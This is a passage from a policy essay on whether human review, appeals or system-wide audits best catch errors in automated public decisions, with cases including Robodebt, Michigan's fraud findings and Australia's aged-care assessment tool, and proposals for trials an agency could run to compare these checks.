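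The review may also have left out many people who objected at the time. According to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), the completed review covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. If people appealed one kind of finding more often than the other, the comparison between the two rates is off by an unknown amount.

The Michigan case is still a strong argument against what the state did, because with an error rate of 93%, even careless reviewers could hardly have made the decisions worse. But it doesn't show that review would help a system that is wrong 5% of the time. The 47.5% reversal rate also reflects poorly on the review that did take place.

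### Would another reviewer have decided the same way?

Decisions can be consistent without being accurate. A benefits system with fixed rules treats two identical files the same way, even when it is wrong about both. Once caseworkers review the results, identical files can get different outcomes depending on who reviews them.

Suppose two claimants with identical files are both wrongly refused, and each caseworker has a 40% chance of noticing the mistake. There is a 48% chance that only one claimant will be paid. This is unfair to the claimant who isn't paid, but refusing both would be no better for her and worse for the other. Inconsistency is harder to defend when it comes from caseworkers overturning correct decisions. If two identical claimants are both rightly awarded payment, and each caseworker has a 3% chance of wrongly overturning it, there is about a 6% chance that exactly one of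 them will lose her money.

Reviewers differ in how often they override a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at a large American health system that introduced AI to detect lung clots. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's alerts, while others accepted nearly all of them, and large differences remained after five years. On average, radiologists rejected 30% of alerts in the first year and 12% in the second. The study cannot establish whether they had learned that the alerts were usually right or had stopped checking them carefully.

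Its data on how radiologists used the software suggest that similar override rates can have different causes. Radiologists who looked at previews of about 8% of alerts agreed with the AI's positive findings 81% of the time, as did those who looked at about 45%. Those in between agreed 91% of the time. The radiologists who looked at the fewest previews may have been ignoring the AI, while those who looked at the most may have been examining it closely.

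These radiologists were looking at different patients, so some of the variation may come from differences between the scans. To measure inconsistency properly, researchers have to give several people the same cases. *Interobserver Agreement between On-Call Radiology Resident and General Radiologist Interpretations* did this for 694 lung scans, without AI. Trainee and staff radiologists agreed on 91.4%. Most disagreements involved scans that at least one of them found unclear, and agreement rose to 96.5% when the study excluded those scans.

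That is fairly good agreement, but over 20 patients would still have received opposite answers. The agreement is also between trainees and more experienced colleagues, and it doesn't show whether AI would bring their decisions closer together. An agency would have to find out for itself whether AI makes caseworkers more consistent when they review benefit claims.

### A trial for one agency

An agency could settle the question for its own system and staff in a few months. Its leaders must first decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment, and how large an improvement would justify the cost of review. They should publish both answers before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the outcome.

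The system would then decide each claim and store its answer, and the caseworkers would review the claims as usual. Experts would re-examine a random sample of the overrides without seeing what either the system or the caseworker had decided. If the caseworkers correct 40% of the wrong results and change 3% of the right ones to wrong ones, they override 4,850 claims a year, and only about 41% of those overrides are correct. In a sample of 400 overrides, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, so the agency could be confident that most overrides were mistakes. It could then weight the mistakes by the harm they do.

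At an hour per claim, the experts would need 400 hours. The more obvious trial would randomly assign claims to review or no review and compare the error rates. Experts would need to re-examine about 11,000 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 5% and 5.85%. That would take about 22,000 hours, more than the agency spends on routine review in a year.

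Random assignment is still the best way to find out how to improve the review. The agency could allow ten minutes for some claims and thirty for others, and have some caseworkers record their own decision before seeing the system's. If the overrides are mostly wrong after ten minutes and mostly right after thirty, the agency has a staffing problem and shouldn't conclude that people can't do the job. If the law allows it, the agency could also leave some claims unreviewed, which would also show how review affects waiting times and appeals.

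The agency could measure consistency by giving 300 of the claims to three caseworkers each, without telling them, and counting how often all three reach the same result. It should include extra overrides from small groups, such as the self-employed, because caseworkers might improve decisions for most claimants but make them worse for a few.

The agency would have to repeat the trial after any major update to the system, because the effect of review depends on how often the system is wrong. If caseworkers correct 40% of the system's wrong results and wrongly change 3% of its right ones, they reduce errors overall when the system is wrong 10% of the time, but increase them when it is wrong 5% of the time.

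## Do wronged people appeal, and are their cases corrected?

Appeals can replace routine review only if people with wrong decisions use them and win. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all 5,000 of the benefits system's yearly errors are wrongful refusals. The agency then refuses 35,000 people, 30,000 of them correctly. If 10% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 60% of those win, the agency corrects

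5,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 300

refusals, and 4,700 stand.

At these rates, the agency would correct many more wrong refusals by getting more people to appeal than by improving their chances of winning. Each extra percentage point on the appeal rate corrects another 30 refusals, compared with 5 for each extra point on the success rate. Even if every appeal succeeded, 4,500 people would still have the wrong decision. The success rate also affects the appeal rate, because people who hear that appeals usually fail may not bother to make one.

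Caseworkers who reviewed every refusal and corrected half of the wrong ones would fix 2,500, though they would also overturn some correct refusals. For appeals to fix as many at a 60% success rate, 83% of the wrongly refused claimants would have to appeal.

### How often people appeal and win

Real appeal rates are far below 83%, at least where anyone publishes them:

| Decision | Period | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeed |
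|---|---|---|---|
| US Marketplace insurance, claims for past treatment | 2024 | Under 1% | About 34% |
| US Medicare Advantage, requests to approve treatment | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, at least in part |
| EU platform moderation, complaints to the platform | First two years of the law | Not given | 30% |
| Australian welfare debts, appeals to a tribunal | March 2016 to March 2017 | Not given | 36% |

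*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, analyses figures on insurance that Americans buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and customers appealed about 263,000 of these, or three in every thousand. Some of the other denials may not have needed an appeal. About a quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, and a doctor's office may just send a new bill.

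Patients appeal more often when a Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan within the public insurance programme for older Americans, refuses to approve treatment in advance. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, the appeal rate rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. Plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients did not appeal about 3.6 million of these refusals, and plans reversed about 380,000 on appeal.

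KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 appeals succeeded 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in Marketplace plans. These figures cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so the fall in Medicare Advantage from 80.7% may not be real. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received. None of the American figures separates automated decisions from human ones, so they are evidence about appeals in general.

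Social media platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users challenged through internal complaints, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also go to an independent dispute body, such as Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could examine the content.

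In another 7,378 cases, or 72% of its decisions, the platform did not send the content and the centre decided for the user by default. The centre did not judge whether the platform was right in these cases, though counting them as wins would give users a success rate of 88%. Its decisions are also not binding, and platforms do not consistently tell it whether they have carried them out. Users with suspended accounts fared worst, as the centre could examine the content in fewer than 150 of their more than 5,000 eligible disputes. Many of these users won by default, without anyone reconsidering their case.

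The welfare figure is much older. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reported that people had appealed 2,699 debts to an Australian tribunal in a year, and that the tribunal had set aside 960 of them. Centrelink is the country's welfare agency.

### What a high success rate proves

When few people appeal and 80% of appeals succeed, most of the unappealed decisions may also be wrong, but these two rates cannot establish that.

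Two agencies can publish the same appeal figures but leave very different numbers of errors uncorrected. Suppose each refuses 10,000 people, of whom 500 appeal and 300 win. If the people who appeal at the first agency are typical of everyone it refuses, 60% of its refusals are wrong, and 5,700 errors remain among the people who did not appeal. If the second agency wrongly refused only 300 people, and all of them appealed along with 200 it had correctly refused, no errors remain.

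Most real agencies probably fall somewhere in between. If about one in ten unchallenged refusals in Medicare Advantage was wrong, there would be as many uncorrected errors as successful appeals. An error rate that high seems quite likely, given that four-fifths of appeals succeed, but someone would have to check the unchallenged refusals to confirm it.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong given the evidence available at the time. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document the doctor supplied later. The patient still needed the treatment, but the remedy might be a clearer form rather than a better decision system.

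How an appeals process is designed can also affect how often appeals succeed. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this may lead plans to examine appeals more closely, which could partly explain why more appeals succeed in Medicare Advantage than in the other two markets.

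### Who appeals, and what might help

Marketplace insurers report total appeals but not who made them, so their figures don't show whether people with less money, less education, poor English or a disability appeal less often. In KFF's 2023 consumer survey, only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal. Forty percent believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

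The share who knew of this right was 58% in Medicare, 45% in Medicaid and 34% in Marketplace plans. People on Medicaid generally have lower incomes than people who buy Marketplace plans, so knowledge of the right does not simply rise with income. People who know of the right may still lack the time or confidence to use it.

Language might matter for the same reason. Appeals Centre Europe offers its forms in seven of the EU's 24 official languages, which don't include Lithuanian, Greek or Slovak. Yet Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovakia were among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person. A few active organisations could account for these high rates, so they are weak evidence that language doesn't matter.

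The obvious remedies are simpler letters, free help and automatic appeals. If the benefits agency automatically sent every refusal to a caseworker, the appeal rate would be 100%, but this would amount to routine review of refusals. The success rate would probably fall, because many claimants would supply no new evidence. Medicare Advantage uses a compromise in which the patient must start the first appeal but the second is automatic. In the benefits example, that would give a second appeal to the 200 wrongly refused people who appealed and lost.

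The agency could test a simpler letter by sending it to a random half of the people it refuses. Each half would include about 2,500 wrongly refused people. If the letter raised their appeal rate from 10% to 15%, successful appeals in that half would rise from about 150 to 225, a difference far larger than chance would normally produce. Experts would need to check the successful appeals, because the letter might also lead to more wrong reversals. The agency could test free help in the same way, and record which groups used it.

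### Can appeals make decisions less accurate?

Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, thinks individual appeals could increase the total number of errors. In his Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he discusses the International Baccalaureate, which cancelled its exams in 2020 because of the pandemic and estimated 175,000 students' grades from coursework and past results. If wealthy parents were the most likely to challenge low grades that were correct, human reviewers might wrongly raise some of them. Poorer students whose grades were too low might never appeal.

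This could easily happen in the benefits example. The agency correctly refuses 30,000 people. If 10% of them appeal and reviewers wrongly reverse one in ten of those refusals, the agency makes 300 new errors, which cancels out the 300 it corrects. If 20% appeal, it makes 600 new errors, and total errors rise from 5,000 to 5,300.

Huq adds that if a model overestimates the grades of students at wealthy schools, those students will not complain, and they may take university places from others.

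This is a real risk, but Huq offers it as a possibility and gives no data on who appealed. The risk also depends on reviewers wrongly reversing a fair number of correct decisions. The objection is probably weaker for benefits than for university places, because paying one claimant by mistake doesn't directly take a benefit from another. Also, most people who claim income-based benefits are poor, though they differ in education, health and access to advice. If better-off people do appeal more, the agency could help everyone else to appeal.

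Huq would rather have a mandatory audit or an ombudsman examine how well the whole system works. One reason is that an appeal can correct a single decision but leave a faulty method in place, as happened in Australia.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated how the scheme started and why it lasted so long.

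A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the scheme took her annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging made it look as if she had earned $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. She then had to prove that she owed nothing.

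Officials knew early on that the method was unreliable. A summary of the inquiry's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. In the same year, the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff calculated by hand. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging. In a pilot later that year, about 60% of the people the department tried to contact did not respond.

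People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate using fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. A department lawyer found no legal error in the ruling, and the department did not appeal, but it continued to use averaging on other people.

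Carney ruled against the method four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the inquiry counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with debts based on averaging, and 114 in which it accepted them. The inquiry found that those 114 decisions had not considered the relevant law, so losing an appeal was poor evidence that a debt was valid.

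The department could ignore the rulings partly because hardly anyone knew about them. The tribunal heard first-stage appeals in private and did not publish its decisions. If the department had appealed to the second stage, the cases would have become public. The department also did not tell tribunal members about earlier rulings against averaging, so each new claimant had to make the argument again.

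The department also had no system for learning from the rulings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, which is about 33 per person.

Adding a human step did not solve the problem either. After heavy public criticism in early 2017, the minister required staff to take a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging, but this meant staff were helping to apply the same unlawful method.

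Officials also misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two officials had acted corruptly, one by misleading the Ombudsman and the other by misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal. In 2018, outside lawyers drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, but the Department of Social Services never had it finalised.

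The scheme began to collapse when two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, went to the Federal Court in 2019. The government stopped relying solely on averaging that November, 32 months after Carney's first ruling. Victoria Legal Aid (2020) put the refunds at A$721 million for 373,000 people, with almost 50,000 more debts cancelled before anyone had paid. The tribunal had rejected averaging in roughly one case for every thousand of these people and debts. (Some people also had debts corrected by the department itself, so this understates how many challenges succeeded.)

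The inquiry concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on such a large failure, which is a strong argument against relying on appeals alone. But the appeals did reveal the fault, and Carney explained it clearly in his ruling. The scheme might have ended in 2017 if the law had required the department either to apply the ruling to everyone or to challenge it in public.

The inquiry recommended that the welfare agency track important tribunal rulings, that the tribunal's replacement publish them, and that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle. However, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) found that most of the four agencies it examined still had no agency-wide approach to learning from appeals. It also noted that in October 2024 the Department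 of Social Services had declined to follow another tribunal ruling, this one on a different way of dividing income between periods, though the department announced this publicly.

### Rechecking decisions that nobody appealed

To learn how many wronged people did not appeal, an agency would have to take a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed and ask independent experts to decide them again. It cannot learn this from the appeals it receives.

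Suppose 5% of the correctly refused claimants appeal, along with 10% of the wrongly refused. That leaves 33,000 refusals without an appeal, of which 4,500, or 13.6%, are wrong. If experts spent an hour each rechecking a sample of 1,000 unappealed refusals, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, and the agency could estimate that between 3,800 and 5,200 errors remained. If it also rechecked a sample of appeals, it could estimate what share of wrongly refused claimants appeal and how many of those appeals fail.

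The experts would have to contact claimants and employers, because errors in a file could lead them to the same wrong decision as the system. They could also ask about income, education, language and disability to find out whether the people who appeal are the ones Huq expects.

Michigan did a recheck of this kind on the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and overturned nearly 70% of them. The unemployment agency was checking its own work, and few systems are wrong so often. But if the state had assumed that people who didn't appeal had no reason to, it would have left more than 40,000 wrong findings in place.

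## Can checks on the whole system replace checks on each case?

An agency would not need anyone to read each file if tests before use and later audits or rechecks like Michigan's worked perfectly. But systems that pass their tests can still fail, and many are never audited. Reading each file has limits too, because caseworkers cannot detect some errors from a single file, however carefully they read it.

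### How a tested system fails later

A system may be used on people who differ from those it was tested on. The American software company Epic sells hospitals a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that the system gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76–83% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) reported 63% for 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The system missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. The hospital may also have defined sepsis differently from Epic, so different patients might not explain the whole gap.

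An organisation may also use a system for something the test did not measure. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted each patient's costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so cost was a poor guide to need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients at the score where patients qualified automatically.

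Sometimes the error depends on a fact that the test data do not record. *Hidden Stratification* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2020) examined a system for spotting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The system scored 87% on the measure used for the sepsis system. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, but the data didn't record which ones. Once the researchers had labelled the drains, the score was 94% for patients with a drain and 77% for those without. A hospital needs the system mainly for patients without a drain, because nobody has treated them yet.

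These systems are now several years old, but a more powerful model would not have fixed a test that measured the wrong thing or left out the relevant fact.

A later test can catch what an earlier one missed. Amsterdam built a system to select welfare applications for investigation, found that it was biased against migrants, and adjusted the training data. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that in a live pilot the adjusted system was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and the city abandoned it.

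### Australia's aged-care assessments

Since November 2025, Australia has used an algorithm to decide how much government-funded help at home an older person can have, without letting the assessor who handles the case correct the result. The assessor visits or phones the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which assigns a funding level. According to Liao, writing for a consumer guide to aged care, early official guidance said assessors would be able to override the tool, but this option had been removed by the time it went live.

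Officials told a Senate inquiry how the arrangement works, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Assessing a person with complex needs can take three hours. The assessor can write notes in free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. The official who formally makes the decision may check that the assessor has filled in the tool properly, but may not change the resulting funding level.

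The department's main argument for this was consistency. Officials said that under the old system, people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of home care packages were at the highest level, but in some places the figure was as high as 60%. Needs probably don't vary that much from place to place. An assessor who saw only her own clients could not have noticed the difference.

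The department had also tested the tool, first in a small 2022 trial in which actors played older people, and then in a three-month live trial in 2023 that collected 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the live trial data in a report included in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Taylor Fry assessed whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding decisions, instead of making them. It did not review the algorithm, and its scope excluded whether the algorithm would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It also urged the department to validate the data further.

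Assessors could override the tool in the 2022 trial, so the government tested a different arrangement from the one it launched, much as the health systems used a cost prediction to measure need. Nobody outside the department audited the tool's actual results, according to the Busselton-Dunsborough Times' *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*.

### What went wrong

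The Inspector-General of Aged Care, the independent official who oversees the aged-care system, gives the clearest account of the fault in a submission titled *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026). The algorithm assesses physical independence first and gives it too much weight. Someone with dementia may be physically able to shower and dress but need supervision to do either safely. The algorithm can steer her towards a low funding level before it takes her cognition into account. An assessor who had just spent three hours with her would probably notice the problem but could not correct the result.

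Taylor Fry had noticed that very few assessments in the first half of the live trial included the cognition tests, and the department had to remind assessors how important the tests were. Nobody has shown that this caused the later problem, but it left the trial with less evidence about people with dementia than you would expect from 22,002 assessments.

The tool also combines 11 clinically validated measures, and Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* points out that their errors compound. If each measure is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, an assessment that uses four of them will contain at least one wrong answer 19% of the time, and one that uses all 11 will contain at least one 43% of the time. A wrong answer does not always change the funding level, but testing each measure separately is not enough.

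Nobody knows how often the tool gets the funding level wrong. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The Inspector-General relied partly on media coverage and anecdotes. At the time of the Senate hearing, the department had received about 800 requests for internal review since November 2025. It had finished 181 and changed the decision in 24 (13%). That 13% is not an estimate of the tool's error rate, because the figures cover all decisions by assessment organisations and people who ask for a review are not typical.

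### Did assessors get the override back?

The government did correct one problem for everyone affected. In April, MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, complained that the system was harming them (*Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm*, 2026). In June, the government changed the rules so that anyone with the diagnosis gets the most urgent priority. This did more than overriding cases one at a time would have. But the change covered only one disease, affected how soon people get help but not how much, and came seven months after the system's launch.

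On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the tool if they believed it had underestimated someone's needs or priority. The minister instead announced a route for referring difficult cases to the head of the department. The department also began letting assessors reopen and amend an assessment. Critics in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called this a "workaround". Assessors can use it to correct a wrong answer, but it doesn't help someone whose correct answers lead to the wrong funding level.

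EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report of 26 October. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had also failed to carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry, on explaining automated decisions and on having a body to audit them. The department defended the tool by citing the live trial and more than 200,000 later assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and the law.

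The Ombudsman recommended letting officials replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. At the time of the report, the law still did not let assessors change a funding level. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithm is due in the first half of that year.

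This is good evidence against launching a system without an override when the assessor has information that the algorithm lacks. It is weaker evidence for routine review like the benefits agency's, where a caseworker spends ten minutes on the same file the system used. It also does not show that assessors would make better decisions overall. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct, and the old system's large regional differences arose when assessors had more discretion. The Senate's bill would let assessors correct only underestimates, so it would leave overpayments uncorrected and probably raise spending.

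Removing the override also made the system harder to check as a whole. If assessors could have overridden the tool and given a reason, the department could have counted their overrides by diagnosis and might have noticed a cluster of dementia cases within weeks. When senators asked how often the officials who make the decisions had challenged the algorithm's results, the department could not say.

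### A pattern the doctors missed

When the algorithm was used to choose patients for extra care, those with very high scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol their own patients with somewhat lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the racial disparity.

A doctor looking at one Black patient could not easily have known that white patients with the same score tended to be healthier. The researchers found this by comparing the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

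The developer could have made this comparison itself, but a test of how well the algorithm predicted costs gave it no reason to. An audit will find a disparity like this only if the auditors have the right records and think to compare the right groups. In Australia, an audit that compared funding levels by age and sex might have missed the problem with dementia.

### What audit duties have achieved

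New York City tried to make this kind of comparison compulsory. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and sex bias every year, and to publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched for these audits at 391 employers and found 18.

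The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so an employer can avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters make the real decisions. Having a nominal reviewer can therefore remove a check on the whole system, just as it can remove the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR.

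Official enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that an employer used a tool, let alone that the employer should have published an audit.

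The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, can examine algorithms without waiting for complaints. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it chose nine algorithms and checked them against a fixed set of requirements, including ones on bias and data security. Only three met every requirement. Its *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 public organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% were in the government's public register.

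The British government has had similar trouble with its register. In February 2024 it required central departments to follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish a description of each algorithmic tool. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the register contained only 33 records in January 2025. The register has grown since then, but its entries describe the tools without measuring how many of their decisions are wrong.

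The Dutch audits found problems because the auditors had legal access and picked the cases. Their results also show how many systems go unexamined. An agency that drops routine review because audits exist in principle may end up with neither review nor audits. For example, the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* lists the new assessment arrangements only as a possible audit topic.

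### Which errors each check can see

Individual review and checks on the whole system are good at finding different errors:

| Type of error | A person reading the file | Testing and audits |
|---|---|---|
| One false fact, such as another person's criminal record | Can find it if the file contains a clue or the person can explain | Can estimate how common such errors are, but will correct only those in the sample |
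| A bias or fault that affects many people | Usually sees only separate cases, though several may raise suspicion | Can find it with the right records and comparisons |
| A policy that is itself unlawful | May notice, but usually has to apply the policy | An accuracy test will miss it, but a legal review can find it |

An accuracy test compares the system's decisions with the policy, so it does not show whether the policy is lawful. A system that applied Robodebt's income averaging perfectly would have scored 100%. Adding a manual step did not stop the averaging either.

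A lawful system can also become unlawful when the law changes. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on automatic decisions to cancel jobseekers' income support without considering their circumstances. The report's title, as given in the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025), describes the problem: "when the law is changed but the system isn't". *Vague and incoherent*, a statement by the Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, calls the cancellations unlawful. A test against the old rules would not have revealed the problem. Someone with legal training has to compare the system's rules with the law whenever either changes, and needs the power to stop the system.

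The choice between auditing the whole system and reviewing each case depends partly on how many errors come from shared faults and how many are isolated. Suppose 3,000 of the benefits system's 5,000 yearly errors come from a few shared faults, and the other 2,000 each have a separate cause. An audit of 1,825 random claims would find about 55 of the shared-fault errors and 36 of the isolated ones. If the agency traces the 55 to their causes, it may be able to fix nearly all 3,000. Correcting the 36 would leave 1,964 isolated errors, whereas caseworkers who caught half of the isolated errors in routine review would correct 1,000.

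The audit can also miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 50 people a year, there is about a 40% chance that none of them will be in the sample. Caseworkers who come across several such cases might report the fault before an audit finds it.

### What would settle it

An agency could have the experts who recheck a random sample of cases record the cause of each error, to learn how many errors come from faults that affect many cases and how many are isolated. If nine-tenths come from shared faults, audits and a good appeals process could probably replace routine review. If most are isolated, somebody needs to look at individual cases, or claimants need to be able to correct the facts before a refusal takes effect.

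The agency could then compare the two approaches by randomly assigning some offices to routine review and others to audits and appeals, with the same number of staff hours for each approach. After a year, independent experts would recheck decisions made under each approach, including ones that nobody had appealed. They would count the remaining errors by type and by group of claimants, and measure how long people had waited for a correction. The agency would need to include many offices, because any two could differ for reasons unrelated to the checks.

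Australia could start more simply by having assessors record the funding level they would choose before they see the algorithm's answer, without this affecting the funding awarded. Specialists in dementia and other conditions would then judge a random sample of the cases where the two disagreed, without knowing which answer was the assessor's. If the specialists usually agreed with the assessors, the government would have little reason to keep preventing assessors from overriding the algorithm. If they usually agreed with the algorithm except in dementia cases, the government should fix how the algorithm treats dementia and let assessors override it in those cases until then.
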